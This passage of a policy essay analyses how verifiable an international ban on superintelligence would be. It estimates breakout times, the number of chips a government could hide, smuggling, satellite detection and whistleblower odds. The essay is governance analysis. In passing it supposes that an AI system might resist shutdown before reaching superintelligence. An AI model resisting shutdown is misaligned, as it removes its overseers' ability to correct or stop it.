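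If there is time, a second, independent test of the same quality helps a great deal. The probability that a party flagged by both tests is guilty rises to 87 per cent, but requiring two alarms lowers detection from 90 to 81 per cent. The second test helps much less if the same thing could cause both to be wrong. For example, a factory that uses a lot of electricity will also give off a lot of heat, so inspectors would learn little from a thermal image that they hadn't learned from the electricity bill.

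The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, allows for this kind of doubt. As Chalmers and Wingo explain, its monitoring network may produce seismic evidence that does not match the radioactive evidence. A government that suspects a violation can ask the suspected government to explain, and that government must answer within 48 hours. If the request goes through the treaty's executive council, the exchange takes up to 96 hours. An on-site inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the council's 51 members.

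A delay of a few days is acceptable unless breakout is extremely fast. Getting the votes may be harder, because the accuser's best evidence may come from satellites or other secret sources that it won't reveal or other governments don't trust. A ban on superintelligence could reduce this problem by allowing quick steps that are easy to reverse, such as shutting down a suspect cluster while inspectors examine it. The parties could then reserve force for confirmed violations.

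False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less attractive. Let α be the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party, and F the harm this does. Compliance is then worth C − αF, and the threshold from Avenhaus's model becomes:

***p* ≥ (T − C + αF) ÷ (T − R)**

Suppose that, in the earlier example with a prize of 20, the other parties treat everyone they accuse as guilty, so a false accusation lowers an honest party's payoff by 9. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate then raises the threshold from 53 to 55 per cent, and a 30 per cent rate raises it to 67 per cent. Inspectors can usually catch more violators by reacting to weaker signs, but past a certain point the extra accusations would do more harm than good.

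### Compared with what?

How much risk the parties should tolerate depends on what they think would happen without a ban. Some critics instead judge a ban against certainty, and conclude that nobody should sign because somebody might cheat without getting caught. Taken literally, this is the impossible demand of the school Krass calls "metaphysical".

Critics have a better argument, which does not require certainty. An undetected violation of a ban may be worse than an open race, because the states that complied have given up their own programmes and cannot catch up. Rejecting an imperfect ban on these grounds requires believing that cheating is fairly likely, that a race would probably go tolerably well, and that losing to a secret project would be considerably worse than losing a race.

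Advocates compare a ban with the danger of having no agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They still prefer it because they think a race is more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that any strategy for building AGI (AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks) without unacceptable risk requires international cooperation.

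Suppose inspectors miss 30 per cent of attempts to violate a ban, which gives a 26 per cent chance of an undetected violation over 20 years, and half of such violations end in catastrophe. The ban then carries a 13 per cent risk of catastrophe. That is worse than no agreement if a race carries a 10 per cent risk, and much better if a race carries a 50 per cent risk. If inspectors miss only 5 per cent of attempts, the ban's risk falls to about 2.5 per cent, which is lower than the risk from either race. Someone who puts the risk of a race at 1 per cent would still reject the ban.

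So advocates must believe that the danger without an agreement is large, and that a ban would remove most of it even if somebody eventually cheated. Delay strengthens their case, because a violation in the fifteenth year of a ban would come after 15 more years of work on alignment, whereas a race might end much sooner. The calculation above leaves out this benefit.

But one argument from Scher and colleagues would also rule out an imperfect ban. They say that accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction is out of line with how governments manage other risks, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. By that standard, a ban with a 2.5 per cent risk would be unacceptable too. The better argument for such a ban is that the alternatives are worse.

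Those alternatives include weaker agreements as well as an open race. *Against racing to AGI* mentions joint work on technical safety and safety rules that don't directly limit capabilities. Plan A is also a weaker agreement, since it would let capabilities rise under audit. To prefer a strict ban, one has to believe both that racing is reckless and that a looser deal would leave more danger than the ban would, given its chance of failing.

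## How long would a breakout to superintelligence take?

Inspectors have to detect a violation in time for a response, so a 90 per cent chance of detection is hard to interpret without an estimate of how long a breakout would take. Published estimates range from months to more than a decade. Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, but much of the variation arises because the estimates measure different periods.

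### When the clock starts and stops

Few of the published figures cover the whole stretch from a first violation to a finished superintelligence:

- The two years that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP is the length of one training run, and the result would fall far short of superintelligence.
- Gan calculates that a country six months behind would need 12 months to draw level with a leader that had stopped. The clock stops at the old frontier.
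- Gan also uses an 18-month "takeoff", borrowed from the team behind Plan A. It starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and stops when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.
- Astral Codex Ten reports the same team's estimate that a project with 1.5 per cent of existing computing power, all of it hidden, would need more than a decade. That clock stops at an intelligence explosion that gives the project's owner a decisive advantage.

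Verification has to be judged against the whole period from the start of a breakout to superintelligence, though both endpoints are somewhat imprecise. A government can hide chips before signing a ban, which completes part of the work before the period officially begins. The last useful moment to respond may also come before superintelligence, if an earlier system can already resist a shutdown.

Between those two points a violator has four jobs:

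**breakout time ≈ assembling chips + finding methods + training + further research**

"Further research" means getting from the first AI that can do AI research to a superintelligence. The sum overstates the total time when jobs overlap, since a government can look for better methods while it collects chips. A violator may also repeat the cycle several times, using each trained model to help find methods for the next.

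### Assembling the chips

A government that openly abandons the agreement already has chips in its declared data centres. It would have to expel the inspectors and remove any restrictions on the hardware. The MIRI draft, for example, would let inspectors require slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running a model but not for training one with 2025 methods.

Rewiring a large site takes time, but a determined owner can work fast. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project.

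A secret project can't make its own chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only ASML makes the lithography machines this requires. It judges a hidden factory for frontier chips infeasible today and probably for some years to come. The project would therefore have to hold back chips that it should have declared or buy them on the black market. That market already exists. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

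If the parties scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a breakout. They chose to leave the chips running under supervision because people would otherwise lose the use of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can track chips well enough. Their draft lets the two leading powers cap annual production of AI chips so that nobody can stockpile them for a quick exit from the ban.

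### The training run

Training time is the easiest of the four terms to calculate:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation it delivers 4 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen H100s deliver 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and would take about five years (1.56 × 10⁸ seconds) to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

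Scher and colleagues get two years for the same 16 chips because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the usual 16-bit kind but about twice as fast. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. A cheat in a hurry would try to meet them, so the times in this table, which assume 40 per cent and the slower arithmetic, could be about 2.5 times too long:

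| Chips (H100s) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | 50,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 80 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 1 month | 19 months |

The middle column roughly matches the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated xAI's Grok 3 at about 4 × 10²⁶. The last column is a guess for a larger run.

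The final training run is also only part of the computing a project would need. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of nine parts other computing to one part final training, a project whose final run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. That would take 100,000 chips four years instead of five months.

More chips would shorten this, but only up to a point. Berg and Ho warn that scaling up involves trial runs that take time, and suspect this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected.

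### How fast the compute requirement falls

Nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence would take. The largest training runs so far haven't produced one, but that shows only that their compute was not enough with the methods they used. If the true requirement is ten times the estimate, the training run would take ten times as long on the same chips.

The compute requirement also falls as methods improve, and estimates of how fast differ widely. Scher and colleagues assume it falls by a factor of about 3 a year, a figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to a factor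 of between 1.8 and 6.3 a year.

Estimates based on more recent models and broader sets of benchmarks are higher. One estimate is a fall by a factor of about 6 a year, which is just inside that interval, and another is a factor of 16 to 60, which is far outside it.

The effect on a small secret project is dramatic. Suppose superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, and the project has 10,000 hidden chips. Starting at once would mean a run of about 80 years. The project would do better to wait for improved methods, and to begin only when another month of waiting would save less than a month of training. If the requirement falls threefold each year, that moment comes when the run would take about 11 months. The last column gives the total of waiting and training:

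| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to cut it tenfold | Total time with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 80 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 5 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

On these numbers, how fast methods improve matters far more than how fast the chips are. Doubling the hidden stock of chips to 20,000 would save the project about eight months at the 3-times rate, and less at faster rates.

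The fastest rates probably don't apply to a first superintelligence, though. All of these estimates measure how little compute developers need to repeat what somebody has already built. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one method, which is to take a model that was once at the frontier and look for later models that match its estimated capability with less training compute. The developers of the later models knew that the goal was achievable, and they may also have learned from the earlier model's published methods or trained on its answers. A government trying to build the first superintelligence would have nobody to copy, so these rates are more relevant to the next government to try.

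### Would a halt to open research slow this?

Those rates also come from a period when a large and growing field published much of its work and had more and more chips for experiments. Under the MIRI draft, most of that would stop. If research then advanced at a tenth of its former speed, a tenfold cut in the compute requirement would take 21 years instead of 2.1, and the project with 10,000 chips would need about 29 years instead of five. Under Plan A, companies must publish their algorithms, so a secret project could keep collecting everyone else's discoveries, and the times in the table would be better estimates.

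A tenth is an illustration, and the true slowdown could be larger or smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives one reason to expect a large slowdown. It finds that over roughly a decade, better methods improved training efficiency about 3,360-fold for models at the scale of 2023, but perhaps only 20-fold for tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Many improvements seem to help only in large runs, so researchers confined to small experiments may not notice them. But 16 H100s can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in about two seconds, and any serious secret project would operate at a much larger scale, where the handicap would be smaller.

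The same paper, however, attributes 72 per cent of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. That is a factor of about 350 at the scale of 2023, compared with about seven in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If progress depends on rare jumps of this size, the average rate is a poor guide to any particular decade. A halt would make such jumps less frequent, because fewer people would be looking for them, but a single one could make a breakout much faster.

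Scher and colleagues also point out that current models need far more data than humans do to learn something, which suggests that much more efficient methods remain to be found.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a laggard gains from other people's ideas. The country that starts six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's methods and catches up in 12 months. If nothing leaked to it, the same equations would give about 20 months. Secrecy would therefore delay this country, but it would still catch up on its own, mainly because its compute keeps growing in the model. A project with a fixed stock of hidden chips would not have that growth.

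### What a ban would inherit

If a ban were signed tomorrow, there would still be trained models, the chips used to train them, and people who know how to train more.

A violator could use the models to skip work, much as Iran could with its stock of partly enriched uranium. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the MIRI draft's limit. Among these, Scher and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴, both of which anyone can download.

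Someone who starts from such a model needs only the further training. The draft forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of it, which 16 H100s would reach in about six months and 100,000 in about 42 minutes. Physicists can calculate how much of the enrichment work is done when uranium reaches 60 per cent, but nobody knows how far a language model is from superintelligence.

A trained model can also help with the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence. That judgment is now dated. In its early 2026 forecast update, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI coding had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months, and that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". If the parties sign later, a secret project could start with more capable AIs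 to do its research.

Delaying a ban also increases the hardware available for a breakout. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. After signing, most of these chips would sit idle or run old models, and their owners could switch them back to training.

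Of the resources left over from before the ban, people are the hardest to control. The thousands or tens of thousands who could contribute to frontier research would still know how to do it, and many would be out of work. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful work. Skills fade and experts retire, so this advantage should shrink over a long ban, though the model weights and published papers will last.

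### From an automated researcher to superintelligence

The fourth term, further research, is the least certain, and forecasters usually call it takeoff. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the argument that AI companies are close to automating their own research. It found empirical support for rapid progress toward this, but said that how much it would accelerate AI capabilities is less well understood.

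The 18-month takeoff in Gan's paper shows why the end of the process could be much faster than the beginning. His model measures capability on a scale from 0, an AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace of progress depends on two things:

**pace = research productivity × √(compute spent on research)**

Research productivity rises tenfold between 0 and 1, because better models are better researchers. Because of the square root, a project needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. With compute doubling every six months, the frontier takes 15 months to get halfway from 0 to 1 and three more to reach 1. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and repeats his main results for a 36-month takeoff. Even at 1, the AI may not yet be a superintelligence, so getting there could take additional time.

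### Seized chips and hidden chips

The length of this last stretch depends heavily on the size of the project. In an open breakout, a government could use all its resources. Berg and Ho calculated in 2025 that a national project in the United States could pool about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times what GPT-4 took, in about 100 days. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho thought planned gas-fired power stations could supply it. They assumed ample money and political support, and acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

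A ban would leave less hardware in place than two more years of unrestricted growth would, but a party that seized its declared data centres would still have far more hardware than any secret project. It could also start with the best methods known before the halt, so it might not need to wait for new discoveries.

A covert project saves itself the confrontation and pays for it in speed. Gan's formula gives an idea of the price. Suppose a project puts all its chips into research and never adds any. It has either all the compute that the leader had at the start of takeoff, or 1.5 per cent of it:

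| Starting point | All the chips | 1.5 per cent of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates machine learning engineering | 22 months | 15 years |
| Halfway to surpassing all human scientists | 5 months | 3.7 years |

The 15-year estimate is consistent with the Plan A team's estimate of more than a decade, which came from a separate model. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips last only a few years, so the project would also have to obtain replacements without being noticed.

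But the estimate depends heavily on how capable the project's AI is at the start. If the parties signed when AI was already halfway up the scale, a project with the same hidden chips would need less than four years. A secret project that stole one of Plan A's legal AI systems late in the deal could skip all the progress covered by this table.

The other weak point is the assumption that progress rises with the square root of compute, which makes a project with 1.5 per cent of the compute about eight times slower. If progress rose in direct proportion to compute, the project would be 67 times slower, and covert breakout would hardly be a concern. If clever AI researchers needed few experiments, the slowdown might be much less than eightfold.

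### Which term the forecasters dispute

Nobody seriously disputes the training-time formula. People disagree about the FLOP that go into it and about the terms on either side.

The AI Futures Project has recently changed its forecasts of when AI will be able to automate coding. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human. Kokotajlo had thought AI would need to complete three-year tasks 80 per cent of the time before it could fully automate coding. In early 2026 he cut that to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change brings the start of takeoff closer but does not bear on how long takeoff lasts. Some independent experts cited by Scher and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research somewhat later, with median dates from 2028 to 2033.

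Other forecasters expect to wait decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The survey is now three years old and predates today's coding agents, but the two main reasons for expecting a long wait still apply.

A breakout might be slow for two reasons. First, if today's methods lack something essential, no amount of seized hardware or training time would produce a quick breakout. Second, an automated researcher might bring steady advances rather than an intelligence explosion. The superforecasters in METR's 2025 study seem to doubt the explosion in particular, and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives them some support.

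MIRI's researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the possibility of a new method, because one that needed little compute could reduce the first three terms to almost nothing.

These disputes matter less for verification than for forecasting. A forecaster who expects superintelligence in 20 years may still see a 10 per cent chance that a government with a seized data centre could build it in two. The parties would have to plan their inspections around the two-year case, just as the negotiators with Iran planned around the fastest route to a bomb's worth of uranium rather than the most likely one.

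## How likely is it that a secret project would be found in time?

In the examples based on Gan's formula, a hidden project would take from less than four years to 15 years, so inspectors who needed a decade to find it might do so well in time or far too late. Nobody has yet had to search for a secret superintelligence project, so the evidence comes from the history of secret weapons programmes and from recent estimates of how many AI chips a government could hide.

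### Five secret weapons programmes

| Programme | Work began | Discovery | How other governments learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | A defector, and inspections after the Gulf War |
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | About 1973 | 1989 | A senior scientist defected to Britain |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 or earlier | An exiled opposition group announced it; intelligence agencies may have known already |
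| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 or earlier | Western intelligence |
| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs |

The dates are approximate, because governments seldom reveal when they first learned of a secret project. When American officials disclosed the Fordow site in 2009, they said they had been watching it for several years.

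Discovery took between two and 16 years from the start of work, and the median was six. Routine inspections exposed none of the five programmes. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared nuclear material in the 1980s while the undeclared enrichment programme grew. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed weapons. Defectors and intelligence agencies made most of the discoveries. Inspectors uncovered the full extent of Iraq's programme only because Iraq had lost a war and had to let them in.

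The two years for Natanz are counted from the start of construction. Iran had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s, so the plant was discovered about 17 years into the programme. The longer count is the relevant one for a superintelligence ban, because breakout time is measured from the first violation rather than the start of construction.

All four nuclear programmes were discovered before the state had a bomb. The Soviet biological weapons programme was discovered too late by Nitze's standard, since Biopreparat's scientists had already turned several diseases into weapons. A delay of six or nine years in discovering a nuclear programme was tolerable because the programmes were slow, and Iraq's might have stayed hidden even longer if it had not invaded Kuwait.

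### What the history can support

The five programmes ran for a combined total of about 36 years before anyone exposed them, which gives an average chance of discovery of about 14 per cent a year. If that chance stays constant, a secret project has a 36 per cent chance of being found within three years and a 78 per cent chance within ten.

But this estimate cannot include programmes that were never found. If there were five more, each hidden for ten years, the total would be five discoveries in 86 years, or 6 per cent a year, and the chance of discovery within ten years would fall from 78 to 45 per cent. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because the five known cases are famous partly for lasting so long. A programme that a foreign government noticed within months, and quietly got its owner to drop, would attract much less attention. Intelligence agencies also have better tools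 now than in the 1980s.

Five hand-picked cases therefore can't give a reliable percentage, but they support the looser claim that a determined state has often kept a large weapons programme secret for several years, even from rivals who were looking for one.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, took a more systematic approach. He reviewed the track records of three kinds of nuclear verification and found that the strongest widely used system of each kind has had no known major failure:

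- for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier to investigate suspected secret sites;
- for treaties between Washington and Moscow, the inspections under INF, START and New START;
- for test bans, the worldwide network of sensor stations.

Earlier, weaker verification systems did fail. IAEA safeguards originally focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although each state involved abandoned its programme or had it exposed before building a weapon.

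This is a good record, but it rests on very few tests. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strong systems, all of which were detected. If there were three, a system that catches only 37 per cent of violations would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching them all. A system would need to catch 29 violations in a row for governments to conclude, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that it catches at least 90 per cent of them. For 99 per cent, the figure that met the assurance standard in the earlier example, it would need to catch 299 in a row. No arms control system will ever face that many attempts, so governments cannot establish such a high detection rate from experience alone.

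The record also includes only failures that are both known and major, so it leaves out violations that are still secret and those that mattered little. American monitoring missed the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe, for example, but this doesn't count as a major failure because the missiles made no military difference.

More encouragingly, governments may have made so few attempts because they expected to be caught, in which case the strong systems worked mainly as deterrents.

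Governments built strong verification systems only after failures. According to Baker, each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one, and governments tightened IAEA safeguards because Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon. With a superintelligence ban, they might not get a second chance to fix weak verification. Baker therefore suggests starting early with a limited verification system for AI, which governments could expand quickly once they had the political will.

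Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track, because they are rare and emit radiation. AI chips don't emit radiation, but large numbers of them need a lot of electricity and cooling. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the problems of verifying AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. His conclusion covers training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, but not research on new algorithms, which can proceed a long way with few chips.

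### How many chips could a government hide?

Plan A gives the most detailed public estimate of how a secret AI project would fare. It first estimates how many chips a government could divert before a deal took effect, and then how far the project would get with them.

AI Futures Project estimates, with an 80 per cent confidence interval, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States carries out its own side of the plan competently. It comes from the team's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quoted under *Plan A*, a July 2026 post about further research.

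The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a member of the team added that this is the figure before accounting for detection. Some of these projects would be exposed later. In the branch of the scenario where China attempts a covert project, the team assumes a smaller stock of about 500,000, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. If 200 million is the right total, the estimates compare as follows:

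| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80 per cent interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert-project branch | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Share that escapes tracing, according to Astral Codex Ten | 3 million | 1.5% |

The 1.5 per cent that Astral Codex Ten reports is slightly above the top of the interval, so it is closer to a bad case than to the team's central estimate.

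These numbers are small shares of a huge total, but even the lowest is 12,500 times the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. A hidden stock also matters more under a halt than under Plan A, where rivals keep advancing.

### What "less than 10 per cent" means

The second question is how much progress a secret project could make with its hidden chips. AI Futures Project estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long to go through an intelligence explosion, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Gan's square-root rule gives a factor of about three for the same cut, so AI Futures Project is more optimistic about how much a shortage of chips would slow a project.

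The difference grows with larger cuts. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so a project with 500,000 has one two-hundredth as much. Under the square-root rule, it would be 14 times slower. If each tenfold cut slows the work six times, it would be about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120 times based on the team's interval. This extrapolates far beyond the tenfold cut that the team estimated, and it leaves out the methods a secret project could copy from legal companies, which would speed it up considerably. The team says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

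The scenario puts the covert project's chance of success at less than 10 per cent. It says that to win, the project "must stay undetected and make fast enough progress", as quoted by a reader in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog.

So the figure combines the chance that a project stays hidden with the chance that it progresses fast enough, and it does not mean that inspectors would catch 90 per cent of such projects. A project with an 80 per cent chance of staying hidden and a 12 per cent chance of progressing fast enough would succeed 9.6 per cent of the time, and the result is the same if the two chances are swapped. In the first case, verification is poor and the deal works because hidden projects are slow. In the second, the deal depends almost entirely on detection. A reader who thinks AI research needs few chips should be much more worried by the first case.

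One member of the AI Futures Project team thought it very likely that somebody would detect a project of this size. In the scenario, confidence in detection is highest by 2040, but that depends on better lie detectors and on AI systems that can audit a facility without leaking its secrets. Neither yet exists in a form that governments could rely on. AI Futures Project also says that many people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that it still has "substantial uncertainty" about them.

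The reader who quoted the 10 per cent figure thought the scenario was much more likely than that. He argued that China might join the deal and run a covert project anyway, because the deal would slow the United States whatever happened to the project. But he was arguing about whether China would try, while the team was estimating whether the project would succeed. His argument still matters for deterrence, because a government that expected to lose little if caught might attempt a project with a 5 per cent chance of success. Over a long deal, several governments might do so.

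Ten per cent would also be a high risk for a single attempt if success meant catastrophe. The example assurance standard allowed a total risk of 1 per cent over 20 years. The team's "less than" 10 per cent could mean a much smaller number, but the team doesn't give one.

### Chips that have already disappeared

The starting inventory is the weakest part of any estimate of hidden chips. To know how many are missing, inspectors need to know how many there were and where they went. The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China gives some indication of how well chips are tracked today.

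Epoch AI puts its median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents within a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made two separate estimates and combined them:

- The first starts from allegations in indictments and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains. These add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false allegations and for undetected cases, Epoch AI gets a median of 530,000.
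- The second starts from the Chinese black market, and multiplies the number of sellers by how much each seems to sell. It gives a median of 700,000.

The two methods agree fairly well, but both have wide intervals. Much of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling investigators have detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although one of its notes gives 10 to 60. It based this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud and did not measure the share itself, so the estimate does not show that a ban's inspectors would find a quarter of all hidden chips.

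The median estimate of smuggled chips is larger than the 500,000 H100-equivalents in Plan A's covert-project branch. The interval around that estimate is 1.3 million wide, more than twice the size of the project that inspectors would be looking for. If a ban began now and auditors relied only on sales records, they could not tell from a discrepancy of half a million whether China was running a secret project or the chips had merely been sold on the black market before the ban.

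These chips are not necessarily all hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal in China, and most seem to pass through dealers who advertise for customers. A government that wanted to comply could find and register many of them, and how quickly it did so would be a useful early test of its intentions. The problem is a government that reports some of the chips and keeps the rest.

Comparisons with Plan A also depend on the date. The 660,000 smuggled chips were about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They would be only 0.3 per cent of a total of 200 million in 2029, and many would be worn out by then. But if smugglers kept moving 3 per cent of a growing total, the stock in 2029 would be 6 million, four times Plan A's median for a covert project. Plan A gives a lower figure because it assumes that the two governments would control new chips much better than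 the United States controls exports now, and that diversion begins only a year before the deal.

One of the cases shows how chip accounting can reveal possible smuggling. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips does not prove smuggling, and many of the allegations in the database have yet to be tested in court. But an auditor can find such a gap by comparing imports with the on-site count, and this one was large enough to justify an investigation.

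Governments may also know about a case well before the public does. The US Commerce Department stopped one company's shipments long before prosecutors published their accusations. As with Fordow, the date a case becomes public is therefore a poor measure of how quickly intelligence agencies detected it.

### What satellites can find

A secret project would need somewhere to house its chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how this small research organisation finds and measures AI data centres using mostly public sources. Its analysts look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories. They then estimate how much power the chips consume from the number and size of the fans on the cooling units. Comparisons with other evidence suggest that about 80 per cent of these estimates are within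 a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Satellite images can also show workers clearing land and putting roofs on buildings. Data centres usually come into operation in stages over months or years, so analysts might notice the construction of a large new site well before a forbidden training run began.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The detection rate for secret projects could be higher or lower than this. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites in the United States and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so an intelligence agency with its own satellites and a bigger staff could cover much more. But many of the sites in the database were found through company announcements, news reports and permits, and a secret project would publish none of these. Finding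 a site that nobody has mentioned is harder than measuring one in a known town.

The chance of detection also depends on a project's size. Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 megawatts are easier to miss and could together hold a significant amount of compute. Berg and Ho's figures for a national project in 2027 work out at about 270 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 140 megawatts, and the Plan A team's median of 1.5 million would need about 410. Older chips would need considerably more power. A covert project with modern chips could therefore be very large by ordinary standards and still be close to the size at which public researchers start to miss sites.

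### What each method sees

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the verification of large AI projects into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing follows the rules, and they must check that no undeclared computing exists, either at known data centres or at hidden ones. The paper describes six "layers" of verification that could do this:

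1. security features inside the chips;
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure things like power use;
4. programmes for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses, but they are not equally useful against a hidden project. The second and third layers need equipment at the data centre, which inspectors can install only at sites they know about. Chips with built-in security could block prohibited uses wherever they were, but this technology still has unsolved problems, and insecure chips might have to be replaced.

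The last three layers need no such equipment, and governments could begin using them with little preparation. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as "unclear". They treat satellite images, financial audits and information from suppliers as less robust supplements. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out small clusters and most research.

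*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford-led report of July 2025, reaches a similar view of what outsiders can learn on their own. Satellites and intelligence can show broadly what another state is doing, such as investing in computing and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing. According to the report, rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort. This forecast is more reassuring because it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many sites. But it applies mainly to computing that a state has agreed to open to checks.

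Grouped by what they look at, the main methods compare like this. Nobody has measured the delays for AI, so the third column is a rough judgement:

| Method | What it can reveal | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Gaps between chips sold and chips declared | At the first inventory and at each update | Poor records from before the ban |
| Power and construction | Large sites and their approximate capacity | Often months before the chips run | Small or obscure sites |
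| National intelligence | Purchases, plans and communications | Unpredictable | Other states may not be able to check the evidence |
| Human sources | The purpose of a project, including research that uses few chips | Unpredictable | Insiders may be loyal or afraid |

The first two methods work best early, while a project is collecting chips and building, and become less useful once it stops growing. Intelligence and human sources can succeed at any time, but nobody can plan when they will.

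### Would somebody talk?

Much of the optimism about detection depends on people. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. A simple calculation shows how strongly. If each insider has an independent chance *q* of exposing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

| Insiders | *q* = 0.01% | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% |
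|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
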